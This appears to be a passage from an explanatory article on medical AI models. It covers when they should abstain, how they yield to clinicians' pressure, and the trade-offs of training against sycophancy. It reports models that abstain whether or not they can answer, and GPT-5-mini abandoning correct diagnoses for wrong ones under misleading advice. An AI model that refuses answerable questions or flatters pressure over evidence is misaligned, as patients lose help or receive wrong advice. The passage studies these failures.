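At 50%, the model had mostly learned to abstain whether or not it could solve the problem, so it would rank first if models were scored on abstention alone.

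*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares two models. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the other answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Out of 1,000 questions, the first gives about 50 correct answers and almost no wrong ones, and the second gives 720 correct and 80 wrong. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Abstention training builds this balance into the model. A separate confidence threshold is easier to adjust, so a developer could set it higher for questions about anticoagulants than for questions about a mild rash.

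Permitting a medical model to abstain isn't enough. The *ROUNDS* prompts allowed it throughout, but after misleading advice from clinicians, GPT-5-mini replaced 116 correct diagnoses with wrong ones and only 43 with abstentions. Small changes to a prompt can also have large effects. On the medical questions in *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), Qwen3-14B abstained 22.6% of the time without worked examples and 1.3% with them. An abstention also may not last, since the models that Guo and colleagues tested gave up correct abstentions more readily than correct answers.

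Asking for the missing fact is usually more useful to a patient than declining to answer. *ATPO* (2026), a training method for medical conversations, instructs the model to ask one specific question whenever it isn't confident enough to choose an answer. This can fail if the model asks about the wrong thing or keeps asking after it has enough information.

### Training against pressure

Xiao, Tian and colleagues also fine-tuned models on examples of sound reasoning under clinical pressure, and report that this nearly eliminated changes of answer. That would be a large improvement in the first row of the invented table, but it doesn't show what would happen in the second. The researchers separately test whether models correct wrong answers when given valid evidence. Three leading models had all answered the training questions correctly, with matching reasoning. These questions are good for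 teaching a model to hold firm, but requiring such agreement would exclude close treatment decisions.

The best evidence of a trade-off comes from outside medicine. Ma, Zou and colleagues (*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, 2026) measured how often four small open-weight models gave up correct answers under pressure and how often they corrected wrong ones after reading a reference note. They then trained the models to resist pressure, to accept evidence, or to do both.

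On a fact-checking dataset, training Llama 3.1 8B to resist pressure made it 32.9 points less likely to give up a correct answer, but also about 50 points less likely to correct a wrong one. On maths questions, training the same model to accept evidence raised corrections by 15.0 points but made it 11.7 points more likely to yield to pressure. Training for both goals did not improve both in seven of the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

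Training a model to resist pressure doesn't always make it worse at accepting evidence. On questions about little-known people and works, this training made Llama 3.1 8B better at both. But the trade-off is common enough that a developer can't assume a model that resists pressure will still accept evidence, especially since studies of models' internals suggest that yielding to pressure and updating on evidence rely on some of the same mechanisms.

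*Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the trade-off between abandoning right answers and correcting wrong ones depends on how much the model is allowed to write before answering. With room to reason, even a challenge that contains no information can help it find a mistake. However, Laban and colleagues found that when the facts are still arriving, longer replies tend to contain more assumptions, which can mislead the model later in the conversation.

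Starting a fresh session from a summary of the conversation can reduce the pressure on the model without making it less willing to change its recommendation. If the summary includes a new symptom, such as black stools, but leaves out a neighbour's opinion, the model still has the evidence it needs and is no longer exposed to that opinion. A developer can test this by adding a decisive new symptom to half of the test conversations and checking that the symptom appears in the summary and changes the recommendation.
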